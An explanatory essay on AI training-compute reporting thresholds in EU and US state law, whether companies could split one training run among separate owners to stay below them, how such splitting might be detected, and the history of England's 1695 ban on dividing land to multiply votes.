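# Splitting AI training compute among separate owners, and what the 1695 law against splitting land for votes suggests

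## Compute reporting thresholds and the problem of split ownership

A compute threshold is a legal rule that imposes duties on an AI developer once training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union and several American states have adopted such rules since 2024. Most of the duties involve disclosure, such as notifying a regulator, publishing a safety plan, or reporting an accident within a set number of hours. A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay below it. They could do so by dividing the training of a single model among several companies, each performing less than the threshold amount of computation. One owner might stand behind all of the companies. English landowners similarly divided estates to gain votes until Parliament prohibited it in 1695. That law has since been repealed, so its history can be studied from enactment to repeal.

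### Measuring a training run

People in the field use "compute" for both the machines and the work they do. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote a different quantity, FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car travels. In that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed. A data centre with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 FLOP per second would need about 17 days at that speed to perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would need about six weeks.

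For a language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

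Meta's Llama 3.1-405B makes a convenient check, because Meta published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of training compute, lists the same figure for the model.

The formula is a rule of thumb. For models that use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, N must count only the weights used. There is also no agreed list of what C should include. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, most published estimates cover only the last pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text. They leave out test runs and later fine-tuning on narrower material. The EU's rule also counts fine-tuning and even the generation of artificial training data. One model can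 therefore have two valid totals, and a developer near a threshold needs to know which one the law uses.

### Why legislators count operations

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists, so they use compute as a stand-in. Researchers have found that when compute, data and parameters grow together, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls along a fairly smooth curve. They call these regular relationships between compute and loss scaling laws.

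Abilities in the everyday sense improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. The article answers that this scoring is often right, since a sum is either correct or it isn't. If the jumps are real in that sense, they justify a close look at any model larger than its predecessors, but they give no reason to think that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP in particular.

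The administrative case for using compute as the threshold is stronger than the scientific one. Nobody can train a large model without a lot of compute. The developer chooses N and D in advance, so it knows before the run begins whether it will exceed the threshold, and an inspector can check the total afterwards. Large runs are also so expensive that a high threshold excludes universities, small companies and individual researchers without a written exemption.

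Critics answer that training compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of a model's danger, partly because algorithms are improving. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that better methods yield gains equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP today will take 7.5 × 10^25 nine months from now, so a developer could stay under a threshold of 10^26 by waiting. Larger models are also not always more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points to xAI's Grok 4, which was pretrained on more data than any model before it, yet assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

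The other part concerns compute that developers use after pre-training. They now get large gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and from letting the finished model reason at length before it answers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that laws based on the size of the pre-training run would become less effective as gains moved to these later stages. He doubted that the EU's wording could cover reasoning models unless regulators stretched it "quite far". Caputo wrote in January 2025, amid reports that pre-training was beginning to reach its limits, and he acknowledged disagreement about them. His argument holds even if those reports were wrong, because it requires only that other routes to capability exist.

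Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* treats the number as a filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve further scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for revising it. The laws partly provide for this. The European Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, and California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature. California and New York both add later fine-tuning to the total, which covers much of the compute that worried Caputo, though not the compute a model uses to answer its users. This defence seems adequate for a rule that mainly creates paperwork, but it would be a poor defence of a ban on models above 10^26 FLOP.

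Splitting is a separate problem from either criticism. It changes only whose records include the operations. The total compute and the resulting ability stay the same, whereas better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Number | What it counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP; separately, 10^20 FLOP per second | Operations to train a model; theoretical top speed of a data centre | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
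| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative operations to train a general-purpose model, including work before release to improve it | In force; enforcement of the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Operations for the original training and later fine-tuning or modification | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Operations for the original training and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
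| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Harmonised with California and New York | Harmonised with California and New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; some duties begin in 2028 |

The executive order was the first working example of a compute threshold, and its figure of 10^26 remained in state law after the order ended. California adopted it first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires anyone who trains a model above the threshold to publish a transparency report before releasing it and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

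New York's legislature first took a different approach, passing a bill in 2025 that covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and she signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amended act replaces the spending test with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

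Illinois is the third state in the group. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised and together a de facto national standard, since developers release their models everywhere at once. In Illinois, the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the audits and the framework for large developers begin a year later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) counts the same three states.

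Europe's threshold is ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", though its provider can argue otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so the duty can arise during training. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but fines became possible only in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The EU amended the Act between those dates, postponing the deadlines for a different category, high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

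Congress may yet displace the state laws. A bipartisan House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July, and *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) called it a possible first comprehensive federal framework. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In New York, by contrast, a proposed second RAISE Act would add independent audits and potentially limit the computing resources AI companies may use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*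 (2026). Under such a limit, splitting ownership would let a developer train a model it could not otherwise train, whereas today it would only spare the developer some reports and a registration.

### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. Epoch names another 22 models that it could not confidently rule out. Only two entries have estimates above 10^26 FLOP (Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26). In September 2026 Epoch gave Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Adding Grok 4 to the list brings the total to at least 34 known models above the European threshold and at least three above the American one.

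Both figures are minimums, and the true number for the second is probably much higher. Developers have released many models since mid-2025 and seldom publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive projections for the start of 2027 were 10 and 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research centre GovAI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028.

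Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute only roughly. Epoch marks its estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range with the American threshold of 10^26 in the middle. When a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch often infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Regulators who want to know whether a model is above 10^26 therefore depend heavily on the developer's report, and that report depends on which compute the developer thinks it has to count.

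### Three companies and one model

Suppose that a developer plans a model with one trillion parameters and 25 trillion tokens of training data. The formula gives

6 × 10^12 × (2.5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP,

half as much again as the American threshold. Three companies, A, B and C, each carry out a third of the arithmetic, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, on machines that each of them owns or rents. One set of weights comes out at the end.

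If each company counts only its own share, none has reached 10^26, and each can tell California and New York that it has nothing to report. Counting this way doesn't avoid the European threshold, because each share is 5 × 10^25, five times that threshold. The developer would need sixteen equal companies to bring every share below 10^25, but only two to bring every share below 10^26. The example uses three equal companies so that none has done most of the training and nobody can settle who trained the model by pointing to the largest contributor.

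A, B and C could be subsidiaries of one parent that appears in all their accounts, or shells whose directors take instructions from a founder who isn't named on any register. They might also be three real businesses that had no connection until last year, each of which wanted a large model and could not afford one alone. In every case, the chips perform the same operations and produce the same model, with the same capacity to do harm.

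The law has to attribute those operations to someone before it can impose a duty. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as amended, defines a developer partly by the computing power that a person used or intends to use, which leaves open whose compute the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is. The law could count the total for the model, regardless of who owns the machines. It could instead divide the total among the companies according to the hardware and contracts in each one's name, or assign it to whoever will profit from the weights or directs the three companies. It is also an open question whether three companies that split the run to escape the threshold should be treated differently from three that split it because none could pay for the whole.

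## Whether one training run can be divided, and whether the division can be detected

Companies A, B and C can share a training run by taking turns or by working at the same time. Taking turns is technically easy. A trains the model on the first third of the data and hands the unfinished weights to B, which continues the training and later hands them to C. Each company uses an ordinary cluster, and only a large file passes between them. Working at the same time is much harder because the machines have to exchange data constantly. Until a few years ago, this was impractical for large models over ordinary internet connections.

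### Why training normally happens in one cluster

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, one for each batch of text, and the chips must finish each step before starting the next. The list of changes at each step is called the gradient, with one entry for each weight. In the usual arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through its own part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion weights, the groups must exchange a trillion numbers at every step, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

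Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a worked example for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that needed about 235,000 such steps. Suppose that the participants have household connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, and that each number takes 32 bits. Sending the gradient out and getting the average back then takes

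2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 ÷ (6 × 10^7) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds,

or about eight days. The whole run would take around 5,000 years.

Distance adds delay too. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and every connection along the route adds a little more delay, as Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Developers therefore prefer to put their chips in one place and join them with very fast cables.

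Rich companies can already train a model across several sites by paying for better cables. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre. Transformer cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Both companies were connecting their own sites, but the same cables would work between data centres with different owners, so for a few large companies the physical obstacle to a shared run is mostly the price of the connection.

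### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It lets the copies of the model drift apart for a while before bringing them back together. Every participant starts from the same weights, θ, and trains alone on its own data for H steps. Participant r ends up with slightly different weights, θ_r, and sends the others the difference:

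Δ_r = θ − θ_r

The participants average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights. With R participants,

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_R) / R,

where α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new shared weights are simply the average of everyone's weights. The cycle then starts again. If H is 500, the participants exchange data one five-hundredth as often as in ordinary training, and according to Epoch AI Douillard's team went that far with only a small loss of performance.

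Later methods also make each message smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, set H at 30 and transmitted only the 64 largest entries out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next message. The messages were 146 times smaller than full ones. Sending them only once every 30 steps reduced total communication by a factor of about 4,400 compared with a full exchange at every step.

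Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself. Each participant holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones. No participant needs to possess the whole model during training, which could matter legally as well as technically.

Distributing a training run makes it more expensive. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, reports that distributed training achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a centralised run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates from simulations that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much over ordinary internet links as in one cluster.

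### How large the published runs are

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is the largest known run of this kind by training compute. Its contributors trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Rahman puts the total at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the result of the formula 6ND. That is about 1/200 of the American threshold of 10^26 and about 1/20 of the European one.

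Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the conventional way on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Llama 2 scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion of short passages, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 scored 84.3. The comparison is loose because the two models had different training data and recipes, but it is still good evidence that low-communication training can produce a normal model at this size. However, Llama 2 came out in 2023, and the best models have improved a great deal since.

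| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | about 1,700 |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | about 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 200 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | about 150,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | about 3,900 |

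Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it was trained on very little text. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the run was a test of whether the system worked at all, and that the company Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days to save money. Pluralis-8B, the model that *Agora* describes, came out in July 2026 after 40 days of training.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network that had hosted Covenant-72B, now without Covenant AI and renamed Teutonic, planned to train a trillion-parameter model. By August the network had produced one with 10 billion parameters. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, its contributors competed for 70 days to improve the best existing version of the model. A new version took over each time it proved better at predicting text, which happened 203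 times. Teutonic-I is therefore a small, public example of separate owners training a model in turns.

Epoch AI found that the training compute of decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs, but still did not expect them to catch up this decade. A legal reporting threshold is fixed, however, so decentralised runs could reach it without catching up. If compute grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2027 and 10^26 at about the end of that year. On that trend, a run with about nine times Covenant-72B's compute should have appeared by now, but no known decentralised run since March has used more than Covenant-72B did. Growth may therefore be slowing, although one large project could restore the trend.

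Volunteers would also have to find enough chips. Epoch AI compares such a network to Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to protein research. A network with that project's peak capacity could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is over the European threshold but only a fifth of the American one. A few companies with large data centres could reach 10^26 FLOP much more easily than thousands of volunteers, because they would have fewer copies of the model to synchronise and could pay for fast links.

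### Seferis and Fist's proposal for detecting a split

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud providers' records are an obvious place to look for a divided run. Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to use these records in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They compare compute structuring to breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit.

They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model, and that these providers can record basic facts about each job, such as the number of chips, the duration and the amount of data going in and out, without seeing the customer's code or data. They also assume that the providers verify their customers' identities and share information about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator.

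Seferis and Fist also assume that developers are in a hurry. They estimate that a large run usually takes about 100 days and that developers would accept at most around 18 months. They aim to make a hidden run take at least three years, by which time other developers' models would have overtaken the one it produces.

Information sharing is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it is only partial, and that the main difficulty is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure. They suggest that providers might begin voluntarily. Even then, the scheme would cover only rented chips, because a developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it.

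The proposal has two algorithms, one to sort jobs and one to add them up. The sorting algorithm uses limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. A job also counts as training if the customer says it is. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, to catch pieces as small as a hundredth of a reportable run. They accept that this will produce false alarms, which they consider much less harmful than missing a dangerous run.

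The adding algorithm starts from one customer's identity and gathers all of that customer's jobs that could be training. It adds up the jobs that ran one after another. It adds jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, because the parts of a single run have to share their gradients. It then combines the two groups. The customer is due for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

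The algorithm would treat A, B and C as separate customers. Each is a real company with its own name and address, so each passes an honest identity check. The algorithm would calculate 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each. It would add these to get 1.5 × 10^26 only if somebody had already established that the three companies belong together.

The speed test partly makes up for this. Performing 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 10^18 FLOP per second. A company that performs 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days runs at more than five times that rate, so A, B and C would all qualify for inspection, but so would any unconnected company training a model of that size for itself. An inspector who visited A would find a run below the reporting threshold, and would still have to discover that B and C were working on the same model.

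A regulator could also extend the adding algorithm to all customers together and look for large flows of data between them. This might well reveal companies that train at the same time. It would be less useful against companies that take turns, since they exchange little except the finished stages of the model. To detect those companies, the regulator would depend more on knowing who owns or directs them.

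Seferis and Fist admit that their method cannot handle a run whose parts exchange almost no data. Their example is a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks that uses only a few of them to process each token. If developers could train these sub-networks separately and combine them at the end, there would be hardly any traffic to measure. Researchers have tried this, but only far below frontier scale.

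Seferis and Fist reasoned from assumptions to their conclusion. They ran no training jobs, tested no provider's records and measured no error rates. Some of the technical background has also changed since they wrote. The low-communication runs they cited had at most a billion parameters and reduced the data exchanged by a factor of 500. They argued that even a thousandfold reduction would leave an obvious flow of data in a frontier run. Covenant-72B had about seventy times as many parameters and reduced the data exchanged by a factor of about 4,400. Its participants still exchanged data at regular intervals, a pattern that Seferis and Fist expected providers to recognise, but a provider would now have to look for much smaller flows than they had in mind.

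### How well providers can recognise training

The sorting algorithm depends on a provider's ability to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings a second from NVIDIA chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. A provider can collect these without slowing the job down or seeing what the customer is computing. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including training, the use of finished models, and unrelated work such as physics simulations and video rendering.

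Their classifier, a program that learned from these records to label new ones, distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other jobs as training. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 non-training jobs would get about 3,000 false alarms unless it first excluded small jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds, improving it in response. Its accuracy still averaged 92.2 per cent on families of disguise left out of its training. On the hardest families, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 per cent, and the lower figure is worse than guessing. The classifier was better at detecting training that used several chips at once, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 per cent. This is encouraging because frontier runs always use many chips, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight,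 while Meta used 16,384 chips to train Llama 3.1-405B.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that Seferis and Fist's scheme would fail if customers could disguise training as something else. But A, B and C would not need to. Each could truthfully declare that it was training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because no American law requires a report at that level. They would have to hide that all three were training the same model, which a classifier that labels jobs as training or not training cannot detect.

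### Whether the owners are few enough to trace

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024) that splitting a training run could make compute thresholds useless. His main example was a rule requiring data centres to verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute. He wrote that such a rule would give anyone who wanted to avoid it "precise instructions": divide the run until each data centre's share is below the threshold. He worried less about the leading AI companies than about some other developer with a stronger reason to hide.

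Because so many people were working on decentralised training, Ball also expected progress, though he couldn't tell how much. Large companies wanted it because no single site could supply enough electricity, start-ups and universities wanted to pool their chips, and Chinese developers needed to make the most of limited hardware. At the time, nobody knew whether data centres with different owners could train a model together. Covenant-72B has since shown that separate owners can do so at 72 billion parameters, so Ball was largely right on the technical question.

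Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study the regulation of compute, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even by combining several sites. A government can track their chip purchases, and the cloud companies among them know which customers rent a lot of compute. If these companies shared information, they could notice a customer who had divided a run among them. Building a secret network of data centres would take a lot of money, scarce chips, suitable land and construction work that is hard to hide.

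Heim and Pilz have the better argument about frontier runs today. Low-communication methods reduce the need for cables but not for chips, which cost billions of dollars at this scale. Their argument is weaker for a fixed threshold, because the same chip performance gets cheaper every year. More companies will be able to afford 10^26 FLOP, even if only a dozen can afford to be at the frontier. The projection of more than 200 models above that threshold by 2030 implies that there will be more developers to watch.

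Cheaper chips make it harder to rely on a short list of enormous data centres, and reinforcement learning may make it harder still. As Transformer noted, this stage of training needs fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training does, so it is easier to spread out. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 separate machines to help train a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, in this way.

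Even if only a few companies own the chips, the regulator also has to find out who is behind their customers. A single cloud provider could rent to A, B and C and send the regulator all of its records, including their names. The regulator would then have three correct entries but no proof that they described one run.

### Chip registries, whistleblowers and financial records

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has proposed an international treaty to restrict large training runs. In his study of distributed training, he considered a developer more determined than A, B and C, one who hides the chips themselves from a regulator searching for them. He concluded that such a developer could exceed every existing threshold. The simulations behind this conclusion rely on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters, and he warns that the exact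 figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

He also assessed what a regulator could do about it, based on his judgment rather than test results. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic, and he rejects limits on connection speeds because they would burden everyone else. He recommends a registry of AI chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice, backed by ordinary financial investigation.

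A chip registry would record who possesses each chip and every transfer until its owner retires it. Rahman considers this especially useful against distributed training, which is less efficient and so needs more chips. Some researchers also want a way to verify each chip's location, but most chips already in use do not support this. Electricity records could help find sites missing from the registry. Parshall (2026) calculated in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even small undeclared sites would often stand out in power grid data.

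These methods are good at finding hidden chips. A registry would be less informative about three companies that registered all their chips honestly, unless it also recorded who controlled each company.

Whistleblowers could supply that information. Rahman notes that a run spread over many sites needs more people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them might report it. Engineers at A would probably know that the weights they were training had come from B, and somebody in each company would know who gave the orders. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, but a programme for undeclared training runs would need its own law. In California, which caps penalties at $1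 million per violation, a share of the penalty might be too small to attract many informants.

Financial records are probably the most useful evidence of a link between companies. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would cost several billion dollars, and he thinks a private company in a market economy could hardly spend that much unnoticed. A, B and C might spend less, since they would not have to hide their machines, but someone would still have to pay for the chips or the cloud contracts. If one investor funded all three companies, or if B paid A for an unfinished model, an auditor could find the payment. The auditor would need legal authority to see the accounts and a reason to examine those three companies together.

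### Whether anyone has done it

No developer is publicly known to have split a training run among separate owners to avoid a reporting threshold. Ball's developer was hypothetical, and neither Seferis and Fist nor Rahman cites a real case.

This is weak evidence that it has never happened. Developers publish little about their training compute, and a successful split would look like several companies with nothing to report. There are better reasons to think it is rare. The state laws are new or not yet in force, and they mostly require paperwork. Rahman thinks the extra cost of distributed training makes it unattractive to developers at present, but that some might pay it if regulation began to hold them back. The publicly known shared runs had a different purpose. Covenant-72B's organisers wanted to let people pool their chips, and they published the model and an account of how they divided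 the work.

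## What the 1695 Act prohibited

Compute structuring is still hypothetical, but English landowners were dividing their estates to gain votes by the 1620s at the latest. Parliament responded with section VI of the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695*, one long sentence containing three rules. The rules are easier to follow if you know how a man's land gave him a vote.

### The forty-shilling freehold

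Each county sent members, known as knights of the shire, to the House of Commons. From 1429 a man could vote for them only if he had a freehold in the county worth at least forty shillings (£2) a year. A freehold was land held outright or for life, rather than rented for a fixed number of years.

In the statute of 1429, translated in *Statutes (1399-1483)*, Parliament set the forty-shilling requirement because it feared riots and feuds if too many people "of little substance or of no worth" voted, each claiming the same voice as the knights and squires. The forty shillings had to be income left after any charges on the estate. The sheriff, the royal officer who ran county elections, could examine each voter on oath about how much he could spend in a year.

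Parliament left the voting qualification at forty shillings while prices rose, so more and more smallholders qualified. A University of Warwick account of the period puts the electorate at about 340,000 by 1715, or one adult man in four. It attributes the growth to inflation and to "artificial means" of creating freeholders.

Owning more land did not bring more votes. A landowner with £20 a year had one vote, and so did his neighbour with £2.

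### How one estate became ten votes

Suppose the landowner with £20 a year wants more influence. His land yields 400 shillings, enough for ten parcels of forty shillings each. He keeps one and signs deeds giving the others to nine men he trusts. The same land now supports ten votes. Ten is the maximum, because eleven parcels would average less than forty shillings each.

The nine are nominee voters, who hold formal title to their parcels on the landowner's behalf and vote as he wishes. People later called such men "faggot voters", after an old word for a bundle of firewood that had also come to mean men added to a military roll to make up the numbers. The landowner could arrange for the nominees to return the land after the election, or grant it only for life. In Breconshire, for example, the candidates agreed that men with leases for life could vote.

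The landowner also had to know that his nominees had obeyed him, which was easy because voting was public. Under section III of the 1695 Act, clerks wrote down each freeholder's name, the place of his freehold and the candidate he chose (full text in British History Online, *An Act for the further regulating Elections of Members*). Section V entitled anyone to a copy for a reasonable charge. These lists, called poll books, recorded individual votes until the secret ballot was introduced in 1872, according to ECPPEC, a research project on eighteenth-century elections.

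A few extra votes could decide a county election. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* records that Thomas Halsey beat Robert Cecill in Hertfordshire by 1,428 votes to 1,412 in the election to the Parliament that passed the Act. Cecill would have won the seat with seventeen more votes, which could have been created by splitting land worth £34 a year into holdings worth £2 a year each.

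### Why Parliament acted

The Act is dated 1695 because statutes then took their date from the start of the parliamentary session, which began in November 1695. William III assented to it on 10 April 1696. On the same day he refused another bill with almost the same title, according to British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 15*.

The reason Parliament gave for the Act hardly explains section VI. The preamble cites the "evill Practices and irregular Proceedings" of sheriffs and other officers, and does not mention landowners or divided estates. Most of the Act deals with the officers' conduct. It sets a minimum period between the summons and the new Parliament, forbids officers to take fees for handling the election papers, and stops sheriffs from moving the poll to another town without the candidates' consent. The Journals of the two Houses recorded decisions and evidence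 but not speeches, so the motive for section VI has to be inferred from the circumstances.

The Triennial Act of 1694 required a general election at least every three years. The Warwick account estimates that elections followed every two years on average. A nominee voter was therefore useful more often than before.

Members were also hearing complaints about unqualified voters while they considered the bill. Cecill tried to prove that some of Halsey's supporters in Hertfordshire had no freehold. In January 1696 the House decided, by 192 votes to 130, not to hear such evidence against a man who had sworn at the election that he was a freeholder. It applied the same rule to a Surrey case that day. In Breconshire, witnesses claimed that George George had sworn to a freehold worth forty shillings a year but owned none, and that the winning candidate had paid him five shillings for his vote. The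 *House of Commons Journal* for 22 February shows that the elections committee cited the earlier decisions and declined to hear further challenges to voters' qualifications. The losing candidate, Sir Rowland Gwyn, had been on the committee named ten days earlier to examine the bill.

These three disputes were about false oaths, but evidence from Clitheroe, a Lancashire borough where the right to vote was tied to particular houses, was much closer to the subject of section VI. According to the *House of Commons Journal*, the House heard the Clitheroe report on 12 February, the day of the bill's second reading. A witness proved a deed from John Dugdale to John Dean but said that Dean had returned the property a month later. Nicholas Nowell said that an official had given him a house rent-free for some months on condition that he voted as the official did. Robert Page had promised in his lease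 to vote as his landlord directed.

This shows that members knew about temporary deeds and obedient tenants before they passed section VI, though it doesn't prove that Clitheroe inspired the section. Part of the section was already in the bill when it reached the House of Lords, since one of the Lords' amendments, listed in the *House of Commons Journal* for 24 March, only corrected "Mortgage" to "Mortgagee".

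### Who receives the rents

Section VI begins with trusts and mortgages, in which one person has formal title to land and another may have the use of it. A trustee holds land for a beneficiary, whom the Act calls the "Cestui que trust". In a mortgage of the period, the borrower (the mortgagor) transferred the land to the lender (the mortgagee) as security and got it back on repaying the debt. In both cases two people could claim a vote for the same land.

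The Act gives the vote to whoever has the benefit of the land. A trustee or mortgagee may vote only if he is "in actuall possession or receipt of the Rents and Profitts". Otherwise the vote goes to the beneficiary in possession or the borrower. An official applying this rule has to find out whether a trust or mortgage exists, and then who lives on the land or collects its income. Tenant farmers would usually know whom they paid.

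Suppose the owner of the £20 estate transfers all ten parcels to nominees, who hold them on trust for him, while the farmers keep paying their rents to his steward. None of the nominees is in possession of the land or receives rent from it, so none can vote. The landowner can vote only once, as the beneficiary.

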